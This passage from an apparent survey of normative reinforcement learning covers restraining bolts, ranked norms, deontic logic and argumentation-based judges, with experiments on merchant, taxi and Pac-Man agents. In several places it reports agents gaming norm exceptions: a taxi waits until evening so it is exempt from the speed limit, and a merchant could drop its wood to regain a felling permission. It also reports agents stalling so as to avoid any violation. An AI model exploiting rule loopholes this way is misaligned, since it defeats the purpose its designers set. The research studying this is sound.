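The automata also read the agent's actions along with the labels of its state, which the original bolt did not allow. A formula can mention unloading directly, whereas the 2022 shielding method required the designer to describe the action by its effects. The labels are a function of the agent's own state, which avoids the problem of the guests whose age the robot can't see.

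#### Counting repeated violations

A formula that starts with ◇ stays true once it becomes true. Without a correction, the merchant would incur the penalty for entering a dangerous cell at every later step, wherever it was, and would have no reason to avoid other dangerous cells. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation.

For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton goes back to its initial state. For example, the merchant must reach the market before sunset after leaving home. The automaton for this obligation starts idle and moves to "pending" when the merchant is at home. If the merchant reaches the market before sunset, the automaton becomes idle again. If the sun sets first, the merchant incurs the penalty and the automaton also becomes idle, because the deadline has passed.

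A maintenance obligation, by contrast, remains in force after a violation. Suppose the merchant must keep a lamp lit from the moment it enters the forest until it leaves. If the lamp goes out, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so three steps in the dark incur three penalties. Returning to the initial state would cancel the duty for the rest of the journey.

For a punctual obligation, the reset keeps the automaton in its initial state, so it adds nothing to the agent's memory. The bolt then amounts to an ordinary penalty in the reward function, the method criticised in the first section. But the designer writes a readable formula for each norm, and a program works out where the penalties fall. The automata are useful for duties with deadlines, which an ordinary reward function can't represent.

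#### Exceptions as refunds

A permission gives the agent a bonus that cancels the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a ban on extracting wood, which carried a penalty of 100, and a permission to extract wood when the merchant had none, which carried a bonus of 100. After training, the merchant felled exactly one tree.

The refund works as long as only one permission applies at a time. Suppose a merchant is penalised 5 for each step it spends in danger, and two separate permissions allow it to be there, one for merchants with an armed escort and one for merchants with a royal licence. A merchant with both would incur one penalty and receive two bonuses, so it would gain 5 per step in danger. The designer would have to rewrite the second permission to exclude merchants covered by the first. Defeasible deontic logic doesn't have this problem, because a permission only blocks the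 ban, and a second permission has no further effect.

### The merchant with penalties of 5 and 120

For the pacifist norms, Neufeld and colleagues used this bolt:

- ◇at_danger, penalty 5
- ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), penalty 120

A merchant under attack incurs a penalty of 5 in any step where it unloads, and 125 in any step where it fights or tries to flee. When a single formula joined the two norms, the second norm disappeared. Here it remains because it has its own formula and penalty.

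After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources. This is correct on the sub-ideal reading. Norm-guided training achieved the same result only after Neufeld added a separate stage to count violations.

In this test the game forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it couldn't avoid danger by staying home. The result shows that the merchant can tell a bad violation from a worse one, but not that it would have set out without being forced.

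Another test required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, with a penalty of 50. The merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. Unlike the theorem prover, the bolt can handle deadlines in general. It also needs less computation, because a program can store each automaton as a table.

Neufeld and colleagues found all these penalties by trial and error. This is manageable for two norms on a small map, but it does not guarantee that a penalty is large enough everywhere.

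### One objective for each norm

In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as an objective of its own. The objective for norm i gives −1 at each step where the agent violates the norm and 0 otherwise. With N norms and the task reward R, the agent's total reward is the weighted sum

R′ = R − r₁V₁ − r₂V₂ − … − r_N V_N,

where Vᵢ is 1 if the agent violates norm i at this step and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same reward as before, but the penalties rᵢ are now weights, and the agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each norm.

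The new form makes it possible to define the agent's goal as a maximally compliant policy, which is one that no other policy beats on any norm's objective from any state. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. The proof is short because each violation counts as −1, so maximising the value minimises violations. Norm-guided training minimised only the number of steps with a violation.

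A maximally compliant policy doesn't always exist. The paper gives a sufficient condition for one:

In every state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms at once.

This condition rules out dilemmas. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset and must stay out of danger, and every route to the market begins in a dangerous cell. Setting out is the best action for the first norm and staying put is the best for the second, so the condition fails. The same two norms would satisfy the condition on a map with a safe road, so a designer can't check it from the norms alone.

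The pacifist norms satisfy it even though one of them is contrary-to-duty. Staying out of danger is optimal for both norms. Once the merchant is in danger and under attack, unloading is optimal for the second norm and, for the first, no worse than fighting.

Because the count is discounted, a maximally compliant agent that can't avoid a violation will put it off for as long as it can.

### Ranking the norms and finding the weights

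To handle dilemmas, Neufeld and colleagues introduce ordered normative restraining bolts, in which the designer ranks the norms instead of setting penalties. The agent should follow what they call a prioritized compliance policy, which is selected by a lexicographic order over the norms' objectives. Each stage of the selection leaves at least one policy, so such a policy always exists.

The agent still learns from a weighted sum, so a program converts the ranking into weights before training. Neufeld and colleagues adapt the program's two steps from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

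The first step is an algorithm called convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration calculates the value of the best policy for one set of weights. The convex hull version keeps a list of value vectors, one for each policy that is best under at least some weights. On the tiny map, each vector has two entries, the negative of the discounted number of violations and the discounted profit:

- obeying: (0, 75.37)
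- breaking the norm: (−0.6561, 143.04)
- stalling: (0, −10.29)

Stalling is never best, because obeying has the same number of violations and more profit. The program drops it and keeps the other two.

The second step solves a linear program to find the smallest weights that make the prioritized compliance policy beat every other policy on the list by a small margin. Here the only condition is 75.37 > 143.04 − 0.6561r, which gives r > 103.14, as before.

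In the worst case, the number of policies on the list is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, including those of the automata. Four actions and 20 states already give over a trillion policies. For the test with conflicting norms described below, the calculation took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor. Calculating the other weights needed only an ordinary laptop. For larger games, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces this calculation with a search by sampling.

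The calculation also loses some of the appeal of Q-learning, which ordinarily needs no model of the environment. In this form the method does need one, because value iteration uses the transition probabilities. Finding the value of the right policy also takes most of the computation needed to find the policy itself, so the training that follows looks partly redundant.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that learn a lexicographically optimal policy directly, without weights. At each stage, the algorithms keep any policy that falls short of the best by no more than a set tolerance. With a suitable tolerance on the norm objective, an agent could accept a tiny risk of a violation instead of freezing as Neufeld's Pac-Man did in the larger maze.

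### What the ordered merchant learned

Neufeld and colleagues tested the ordered bolt on three sets of norms.

| Norms | Calculated weights | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; stay out of danger (lower priority) | 15.5 and 57.5 | crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived before sunset |
| Stay out of danger; unload if attacked there | 2.9 and 67.7 | unloaded in the first area and avoided the second |
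| Don't extract wood; from step 15, a merchant without wood may | 88.1, with a refund of 88.1 | left the first tree alone, felled the second and then obeyed the ban |

The first test is the hardest because its two norms conflict. With only the ban on danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. So an agent may still stall to avoid a violation, even though penalties take away the reward for stalling. Once the duty to reach the market was added, the merchant set out and broke the lower-priority norm only once.

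In this test, the more important norm has the smaller weight, 15.5 compared with 57.5 for the less important one. The weight measures how much the agent stands to gain from a violation, not how much the norm matters. The merchant probably needs little extra incentive to obey the more important norm because it already has reason to reach the market, while the resources beyond the second dangerous area give it a strong incentive to violate the other.

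The same ban on danger has a weight of 57.5 in the first test and only 2.9 in the second. The second test again forced the merchant to move towards the market, which may explain part of the difference. The duty to unload probably explains much of the rest, since a merchant that has to give up its goods gains little by visiting the bandits. A norm's penalty therefore depends on the other norms in force, and a penalty copied into another system may be far too small.

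The 2024 penalties of 5 and 120 were both above the minimums of 2.9 and 67.7 calculated for the same two norms. Trial and error had produced large enough penalties, but the designers had no way of knowing by what margin.

### Changing the norms

Because each norm has its own table of Q-values, a program can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0 and restore it later. In the third test, the permission to extract wood had a weight of 0 until step 15. The designer may have to solve the linear program again after such a change, but doesn't have to repeat the longer calculation. This improves on the first normative bolt, which needed retraining after every change.

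The saving has limits. A new norm has no table yet, so the agent still has to train on it. The stored values also come from training under a particular set of norms, and changing the weights doesn't recalculate them. An agent standing next to a tree can compare felling it with walking on, which is the kind of choice the third test involved. But a merchant that had always left trees alone might not make a long detour to reach one after the ban ended, because its tables may not include the value of going there to fell it. Neufeld and colleagues don't report testing this.

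### A price or a duty

The normative bolt captures several features of obligations that a single temporal formula does not. An agent can violate a norm while the norm stays in force, two violations are worse than one, and a contrary-to-duty obligation gives guidance after the first violation. But the agent receives only a number, which could also represent something other than an obligation.

A road toll of 5 per step and a ban on the road with a penalty of 5 per step produce the same reward function. We distinguish them because only someone who pays a fine has done something wrong, but the agent can't make that distinction. Whether the agent complies also depends on market prices. Suppose the penalty for felling the tree is 110, which is enough while wood sells for 100. If the price of wood rises to 200, the penalty needed becomes 50 + 200γ⁶, or 156.29, and a newly trained merchant would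 fell the tree even though the norm hasn't changed.

The ordered bolt answers part of this objection. The designer supplies a ranking and the program calculates the penalty it requires, so the program can raise the penalty when the price goes up. The ranking then states the duty, and the penalty is just the means of teaching it. But this holds only for the environment used in the calculation. If the price rises after training, the agent's policy stays the same until someone repeats the calculation and the training.

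Tulcan objects in *Built to Behave* (2026) that both kinds of normative bolt are too strict in another respect. They allow a violation only where the normative system provides for one, and no set of rules covers every situation. Tulcan proposes a version of the ordered bolt that also allows a violation when the values behind the norms justify it.

#### Seeking out an exception

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a norm without violating it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In one of his examples, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when he is next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

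The refund for permissions makes this possible. A merchant permitted to fell a tree only when it has no wood could drop its wood and then fell the next tree. The penalty and the refund cancel out, so the merchant loses only what the game deducts for unloading outside the market. If felling a tree earns more than that, the merchant could do this at every tree.

To remedy this, Alcaraz distinguishes a violation from mere non-compliance, which is doing what a norm forbids while an exception applies. The agent is responsible for the exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. In the simplest version, the agent first minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximises its reward. The merchant could still fell its first tree, because it started without wood and so is not responsible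 for that exception. It would avoid dropping wood to fell another, because it would then be responsible for the exception.

### Where the constitutive norms went

A violation specification can use only the labels that the labelling function provides. The merchant's formula is ◇at_danger, where at_danger is a label in the published game. The code that assigns this label already defines what counts as danger. The papers on normative bolts deal only with regulative norms, as Neufeld and colleagues stated in 2026.

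One way for a designer to use the constitutive norm "a cell where bandits wait counts as danger" is to write the concrete fact into the formulas, so that the ban uses ◇at_bandits. If cells beside a cliff later count as dangerous too, the designer must change this to ◇(at_bandits ∨ at_cliff) and make the same change in every other formula about danger. Boella and van der Torre used their property example to warn against this duplication.

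The other option is to derive the institutional facts before the automata read the labels. Let L(s, a) be the concrete labels for state s and action a. In the notation of input/output logic, the automata would read

out(Const, L(s, a)) ∪ L(s, a).

This is the inner part of the two-stage calculation from 2006, and the penalties replace the outer part. A program could do the inner part in advance and store the results, as with Neufeld's normative filter, though none of the published bolts does so. The formulas would stay as they are, and the constitutive norms would remain a list that people can read and amend.

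Even then, changing a constitutive norm would be harder than suspending a regulative one. If cliffs start to count as dangerous, the penalties apply in new places and the table of Q-values for the ban on danger is no longer correct. Setting that ban's weight to 0 doesn't help, because it removes the whole ban. The agent has to train again, although no regulative norm has changed.

De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that, for the alcohol rule in their party example, the bolt could get a guest's age from a commercial face-recognition service. The label "minor" would then combine the program's guess about a face with a legal rule about who counts as a minor. If the robot refuses wine to an adult, the error could lie in either, and the formula that triggered the penalty would be the same in both cases.

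## Obligations derived from utilities, reasons and arguments, 2018–2026

The methods in the earlier sections start from norms that a designer has written down and, where they conflict, ranked or weighted. Other researchers derive obligations from the value of the agent's options, from reasons that people teach the agent case by case, or from arguments between the people its actions affect.

### What the best actions guarantee

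Stit logic is the logic of "seeing to it that". It represents the future as a tree whose branching points are moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, the agent's possible actions divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. By acting, the agent limits the future to one group, and the agent sees to it that φ if φ holds on every history in that group.

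In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty gave each history a value and held that an agent ought to see to it that φ if all its best actions guarantee φ. One action is better than another only if it does at least as well however the rest of the world behaves, and sometimes does better. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use a probabilistic version, expected act utilitarianism, which compares actions by their expected value.

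Suppose a history is worth 0 if the merchant stays out of danger, −1 if bandits attack and it unloads, and −4 if they attack and it keeps its goods. The merchant can take two routes to the market. The forest road always leads past the bandits, and the ford leads past them with probability 0.2. The bandits attack whenever the merchant passes. An action's value is the expected value if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards. The forest road is therefore worth −1, and the ford is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2.

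The ford is the only best action. It doesn't guarantee safety, but it does guarantee an 80% chance of safety. Makarova and Abbas express such contents in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), where P≥0.8(φ) means that φ holds with a probability of at least 0.8. The merchant's obligation is then

⊗[merchant cstit: P≥0.8(□¬at_danger)],

where "cstit" is the operator for "sees to it that". The threshold may look arbitrary, but engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of a system's components and a judgement about acceptable risk.

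If the merchant happens to meet the bandits, unloading is worth −1 and fighting −4, so it ought to unload. This obligation follows without a separate rule because the values already rank the bad outcomes, much as Hansson's logic ranks worlds. However, nothing the merchant can do now guarantees that it is out of danger, so it is no longer obliged to be out of danger. If it took the forest road, we can identify that mistake only by evaluating the choice at the time the merchant made it.

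Like standard deontic logic, the definition also makes unavoidable side effects obligatory, such as the pain of a visit to the dentist.

### The mission and the obligation

Makarova and Abbas want to add obligations to an agent that already has a task. Their example is a home care robot that reminds someone to take their medication, helps them shower and makes a simple breakfast. Rewarding the robot for speed is easy, but people also expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. The robot may also let the person linger over coffee. A reward that balanced all this would be hard to design, so they leave the task in the reward and express the expectations in a formula.

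In theory, the formula stands for a second, "deontic" reward. The agent should consider only the policies that score highest on that reward, then choose the one among them that is best for its task (a lexicographic order). But nobody specifies the deontic reward. The designer writes the formula, as for a shield, so the obligation doesn't come from a calculation of value. Makarova and Abbas recognise that if no step-by-step reward matches the formula, we need a logical description of the best histories before we can assign values to them, and the values then seem unnecessary.

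They also claim that satisfying the formula means acting optimally on the deontic reward, which is too strong. Suppose someone builds a bridge where the chance of meeting bandits is only 0.05. Crossing the bridge becomes the only best action, and it guarantees P≥0.8(□¬at_danger), so this formula is still an obligation. But crossing at the ford also satisfies the formula and is no longer a best action.

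### Improving a policy under an obligation

The algorithm handles obligations of the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), which means that, with a probability of at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ does. It starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time:

1. It calculates x(s), the probability that the current policy satisfies Φ U Ψ from state s.
2. For each action a, it looks one step ahead and calculates Y(s, a), the average of x(s′) over the possible next states s′, weighted by Pr(s, a, s′).
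3. It keeps the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ.
4. It finds the action among these that is best for the task, and switches to it if this increases the policy's value.

The algorithm stops when a full pass changes nothing. It relies on the probabilities Pr, and Alcaraz objects that a model of a realistic environment may be too large to store.

Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the final policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change to a single state's action would improve it. A much better policy may still exist if reaching it requires several changes at once.

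The proof has a gap, because step 2 uses probabilities from the old policy. Suppose a robot in a corridor must reach its charger with a probability of at least 0.9. Its policy is to go from the corridor to the charger, and from a side room back to the corridor, so it reaches the charger with probability 1 from either place. Now suppose the side room offers a large reward. Going there passes the test, since the old policy would bring the robot back and on to the charger. But once the algorithm changes the policy, the robot goes back and forth between the corridor and the side room forever and never charges. The algorithm won't reverse the change, because that would reduce the reward. The algorithm could avoid this by recalculating the probability for the new policy before accepting it.

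The algorithm also gives no guidance once the agent can no longer satisfy an obligation's formula, because it then allows every action and chooses by the task reward alone. A merchant that must stay out of danger until it reaches the market would then fight the bandits and keep its goods. Expected act utilitarianism does give the merchant a duty to unload, but that duty depends on values that the algorithm doesn't have.

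Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small problems, one with four states and one with six. They found the true best policies by checking every possibility. The algorithm found the best policy in both tests on the smaller problem. In the larger problem, a robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71.

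Random choices sometimes helped the method escape local optima. In a task where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, the method did best when it chose a random permitted action 40% of the time, finding the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. These tests illustrate how the method works but show little about larger tasks. They also include no conflicts between norms, which Makarova and Abbas leave for future work.

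### Reasons that a judge teaches

Dargasz (2025) argues in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that using rewards to teach morality fits naturally with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other ethical theory, so Dargasz proposes an agent that learns reasons from feedback and acts on them, without the designer having to settle on a theory first.

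The example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the robot may push someone in if it collides with them. Anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them. Following another part of Horty's work, the robot represents reasons as default rules:

- δ₁: someone is in the water → rescue them
- δ₂: someone is on the bridge → don't push them off

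A default rule supports its conclusion unless a conflicting rule of higher priority also applies. If someone is drowning and another person blocks the way, the robot may be unable to obey both rules, so it needs a priority between them. Without one, Horty's logic allows two sets of conclusions, each containing one of the duties, while defeasible deontic logic would give neither.

The robot learns the rules and their priorities from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in what it does. Suppose it has not yet learned δ₁ and carries on with its delivery while someone drowns. The judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds δ₁. If it later chooses wrongly when the two duties conflict, the judge corrects it and the robot adds a priority. A learned rule then applies wherever the same facts occur.

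A separate part of the program makes the robot act on its conclusions. Dargasz distinguishes moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone, from moral tasks, such as a rescue. A shield can enforce a constraint by blocking actions. A rescue takes a series of moves, so the robot needs a policy trained for it. Dargasz proposes training it with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Separating reasoning from action makes it easy to replace one component, but it also limits what feedback can achieve. A judge can add a duty to help injured animals in a single step, but the robot still has to learn how to help them.

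Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and one with a larger state space. The prototype learned reasons from feedback and acted on the resulting obligations. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that learned from a combination of moral and task rewards, and considers the results promising.

However, the judge in these tests was a program with its own rules. The tests therefore show that the robot can recover rules someone has already written, but not what it would learn from people who disagree with one another or change their minds.

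The bridge example also shows a weakness in ranking reasons. If the robot learns that rescue has priority, it may push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and Dargasz argues that this could be morally justifiable. But the person it pushes will then need rescuing too. The priority between δ₁ and δ₂ doesn't depend on how many people are in danger or how likely a rescue is to succeed. Dargasz discusses the objection that the approach ignores consequences and their probabilities.

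If the robot pushes someone into the water, it does at least have a duty to rescue them. Rule δ₁ applies whenever someone is in the water, whoever is responsible, so this contrary-to-duty case needs no special treatment. A duty to apologise would be harder to derive. The robot owes an apology only if it pushed the person, so its facts would have to include who caused the fall.

### Arguments between stakeholders

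Alcaraz's 2026 thesis compares a reinforcement learning agent to Pinocchio, who pursues whatever rewards him and needs Jiminy Cricket's advice. In the thesis, the adviser is a judge program containing a model, or "avatar", of each stakeholder. For a self-driving taxi, the stakeholders might be the taxi company and the police. The architecture, π-NoCCHIO, combines Neufeld's norm-guided agent with two earlier systems in which programs argue about or judge an agent's behaviour.

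The judge uses abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It treats arguments as points in a graph, with arrows from each argument to those it attacks. The "grounded extension" is a cautious set of acceptable arguments. To find it, we accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject every argument that an accepted one attacks. We then accept any argument if we have rejected all its attackers, and repeat both steps until nothing changes.

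Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road near a car park, and the norm is F(stop | on_road). The graph contains three arguments:

- the norm itself
- "the vehicle is a taxi", which the company uses to attack the norm
- "there is a parking spot nearby", which the police use to attack the company's argument

Nothing attacks the parking argument, so we accept it and reject the company's argument. The norm has no remaining attacker, so it applies. The taxi has stopped, which violates the norm.

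Constitutive norms supply these arguments. For the police avatar, a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces counts as a nearby parking spot. The judge carries out the following steps for each regulative norm:

1. It extracts facts from the state that the agent has reached.
2. It applies each avatar's constitutive norms to find which arguments hold, and combines them in one graph.
3. It calculates the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the conflict remains and leaves the norm undecided, the norm doesn't apply.
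4. It returns −1 if the norm applies and the agent has not complied, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns from the sum of these judgements as Neufeld's norm-guided agent does, putting the avoidance of violations before its task. Unlike Neufeld's supervisor, the judge assesses what has happened and leaves the agent to learn how to avoid violations. The designer can remove the avatars after training to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnect them if investigators need to examine an accident.

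#### The merchant before the judge

Suppose the merchant is under attack, and the extracted facts are at_bandits and attack. A constitutive norm counts a cell with bandits as danger, which adds the fact at_danger. No argument attacks the ban on danger, so the ban applies. But step 4, as Alcaraz defines it, checks compliance only against the extracted facts. Since at_danger isn't one of them, the judge finds no violation.

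The taxi doesn't have this problem because the code that extracts the facts already compares its speed with the limit and outputs "speeding". Constitutive norms help determine whether an exception applies, but the code determines what counts as breaking the norm. We could fix the problem by also checking compliance against the derived facts. Fighting would then score −2 and unloading −1, provided the facts record whether the merchant has unloaded. The merchant would unload, and we wouldn't need the extra stage that Neufeld used to count violations.

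Alcaraz also recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations when journeys have a fixed maximum length. Violations far in the future then count in full, which avoids the problem on Neufeld's map with four dangerous areas.

#### The taxi tests

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10 by 10 grid where a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building. The norms banned driving on the pavement and, with exceptions, speeding and stopping on the road. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop.

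In the basic version, the taxi scored 77 without breaking a norm, when the highest possible compliant score was 79. It lost two points because it could tell the time only in blocks of five steps, so it didn't know exactly when the morning would end. During the morning it counted as out of service and couldn't use the taxi exception to stop on the road.

Another version removed the penalty for waiting without a passenger. The taxi then achieved the highest possible score, 140.5, by waiting until evening, when a taxi carrying a passenger counted as late and was therefore exempt from the speed limit. The constitutive norm about lateness worked as written, but the taxi had learned to meet its conditions. Alcaraz identifies this as norm avoidance.

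In a third version, a human operator could intervene to keep the speed limit in force even when an exception would normally apply. Alcaraz simulated these interventions at random, with a probability of 10%, and the taxi learned to obey.

The last version had a shortcut across a small piece of pavement. An agent with a strict lexicographic order stayed off the pavement, while one with a tolerance of one violation took the shortcut and earned more. The agent applies this tolerance at each step rather than to the whole journey, so on a map with ten such shortcuts it could break the norm ten times.

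The tests show that a judge based on arguments can train an agent in a small world. They compare only two versions of the same architecture, so they don't show whether this architecture does better than Neufeld's norm-guided agent. None of the three norms is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

#### Learning the exceptions

For the taxi, a person had to write all the arguments and attacks. Alcaraz proposes an algorithm, ARIA, that learns them from data. It starts with a single argument and adds attacks step by step to find a small graph that correctly predicts whether people performed a given act.

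Across six standard datasets, ARIA classified an average of 91.5% of cases correctly, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common statistical method. This lead comes from one dataset, on heart disease. On the other five, the support vector machine averaged 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%, though ARIA has the advantage that a person can read its graph.

The six datasets cover subjects such as flowers, wine and medical diagnoses, which have little to do with norms. A further test used 200 choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, and ARIA was 98.4% accurate on the cases kept for testing. But Alcaraz evaluated ARIA and the taxi separately, so no experiment has tested the whole pipeline from data to behaviour.

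Learning exceptions from behaviour also risks confusing what people do with what they are permitted to do. If most drivers speed on empty roads, ARIA could learn that an empty road is an exception to the speed limit. Alcaraz makes a similar objection to an earlier method that infers norms from observed behaviour, and that objection also applies to ARIA.

### Where the rules come from

The table compares the three approaches, using the merchant for the contrary-to-duty case.

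| | Expected act utilitarianism | Learned reasons | Argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of obligations in theory | what all the best actions guarantee | default rules that a judge teaches | norms that survive the stakeholders' arguments |
| Source in the experiments | a formula from the designer | feedback from a rule-based program | norms, arguments and attacks written by hand |
| Constitutive norms | no separate rules; the labels contain them | no separate rules; reasons lead directly from facts to duties | yes, but mainly to decide on exceptions |
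| Merchant under attack | ought to unload, but the algorithm lets it fight | ought to unload if the judge has taught that rule | unloads to reduce violations, if derived facts count |

In all three sets of experiments, a person had already written the rules in some form. The argumentation graph also encodes priorities, though in a different form. A one-way attack from the parking argument on the taxi argument has the same function as a superiority relation between two rules.

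Unlike the earlier methods, separate avatars allow stakeholders to have different constitutive norms. Suppose the police count a car park within 40 metres as nearby, but the taxi company counts only one within 10 metres. If the car park is 30 metres away, the police avatar produces the parking argument and the company's avatar doesn't. The judge combines the arguments from both, so the parking argument enters the graph even if the company ranks above the police. The ranking matters only when arguments attack each other, so when stakeholders disagree about what counts as nearby, the broader definition always applies.

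## Neural-network policies and perceived facts, 2025–2026

Almost every agent described so far worked in a small world and received its facts from a program that made no mistakes. The merchant's game reports at_danger, and Alcaraz's taxi is given its exact distance from the car park. Since 2025, researchers have applied norms in worlds too large for a table of Q-values, using a neural network instead. One group has also tested an agent whose facts come from a camera.

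### Why tables and exact weights fail

In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets. Each pellet is either eaten or not, so the pellets alone allow 2⁵⁵ combinations, about 36 quadrillion. Most of these never occur in play, but even a tiny fraction would be too many for a table of Q-values. Restraining bolts enlarge the table further, because each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. Ten norms with two-state automata can make it 1,024 times as large.

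The exact calculation of penalties for ordered bolts reaches its limit sooner, needing up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in the merchant's small forest. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi Objective*, also found scaling up difficult. The agents learned to obey their norms and win most games in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but did less well in a more complex one.

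### Bolts for neural networks

Neufeld and colleagues combined restraining bolts with two standard methods of deep reinforcement learning. The first, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes a description of the state and estimates a Q-value for each action. It uses the same kind of correction as ordinary Q-learning, but each correction changes the network's parameters instead of a single table entry, so it also affects the estimates for similar states. To keep training stable, the program stores recent steps and learns from random samples of them.

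The second method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns the policy directly. Its network gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let Adv be its advantage, meaning how much better it did than the average action. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv ),

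where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this quantity, but raising it further in the same update does not. The policy therefore changes in small steps.

The bolt works as before. The network receives 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and the current state of each automaton, which shows, for example, whether a deadline is still pending. In another version, the network receives the game's screen in greyscale, two frames at a time so that it can detect movement.

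All the penalties go into a single reward, because standard software for deep reinforcement learning doesn't support a separate objective for each norm. The ordered bolt of 2025 could suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0. But a network trained on the total reward has no separate values for each norm, so the designer has to retrain it whenever the norms change.

### The case against a strict order

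The ordered bolt also relied on a lexicographic ranking of the norms, which Neufeld and colleagues now reject for worlds that involve chance. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Under a strict ranking, the car stays in the garage, because every trip carries some risk of collision, however small, and staying in the garage carries none.

The car's other norms also have no effect on its behaviour. For example, a second norm obliging it to take an injured person to hospital could only decide between policies with exactly the same risk of a collision, and two policies rarely have exactly the same risk. In Neufeld's 2022 work, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position for much the same reason.

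One could keep the strict order and change the norm, for instance by limiting the probability of a collision, as Makarova and Abbas do with their thresholds, or treat small differences as ties. Both repairs require choosing a number, which a ranking was supposed to avoid. The argument is therefore sound against a strict ranking of expected violations but doesn't rule out every ranking of norms.

Neufeld and colleagues choose a number too. They try out different penalties, train policies with them, and give each result a score:

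ζ = E[G / G_max] + Σ b^w(i) · E[1 − vᵢ / vᵢ_max].

Here G is the game's total reward, vᵢ is the number of times the agent violates norm i, and the subscript "max" marks the highest possible value. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest score is the lexicographic one. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately use a smaller value, b = 10.

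Suppose the norm with rank 2 can be broken once a game and the norm with rank 1 twice. With b = 10, one extra violation of the higher norm in 100 games lowers the score by 1, and preventing 20 violations of the lower norm offsets this. With b = 100, offsetting it would require preventing 200 violations of the lower norm, which is every violation possible in 100 games.

In tests on norms with these ranks, larger values of b improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower norm much worse. This supports a weaker order, at least in Pac-Man, but it does not show that 10 is the right value for a car, where the higher norm may protect lives.

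The search also takes a lot of computation. For each set of norms, the program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies with each, and tested every policy on 1,000 games. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with runs that long needs about 2,500 core-hours. Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the merchant's game, where it found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same policy.

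### Pac-Man with a deadline and a conflict

The Pac-Man tests used four norms:

- a ban on eating ghosts
- a permission to eat blue ghosts, which leaves only orange ones forbidden
- a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100
- a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for one turn after eating a ghost

The duty to eat a ghost conflicts with the ban and has priority over it. The table gives averages per game for agents that received features instead of images. Each row covers 20 separately trained policies, which played 10,000 games each.

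| Norms | Method | Duty to eat violated | Violations of the ban | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Ban | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Ban | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Ban, blue permitted | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Ban, blue permitted | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
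| Duty to eat | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Duty to eat | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Ban and duty to eat | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Ban and duty to eat | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Ban, duty to eat, duty to stop | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| Ban, duty to eat, duty to stop | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

(The first two rows count what would have been violations if the norms had applied.)

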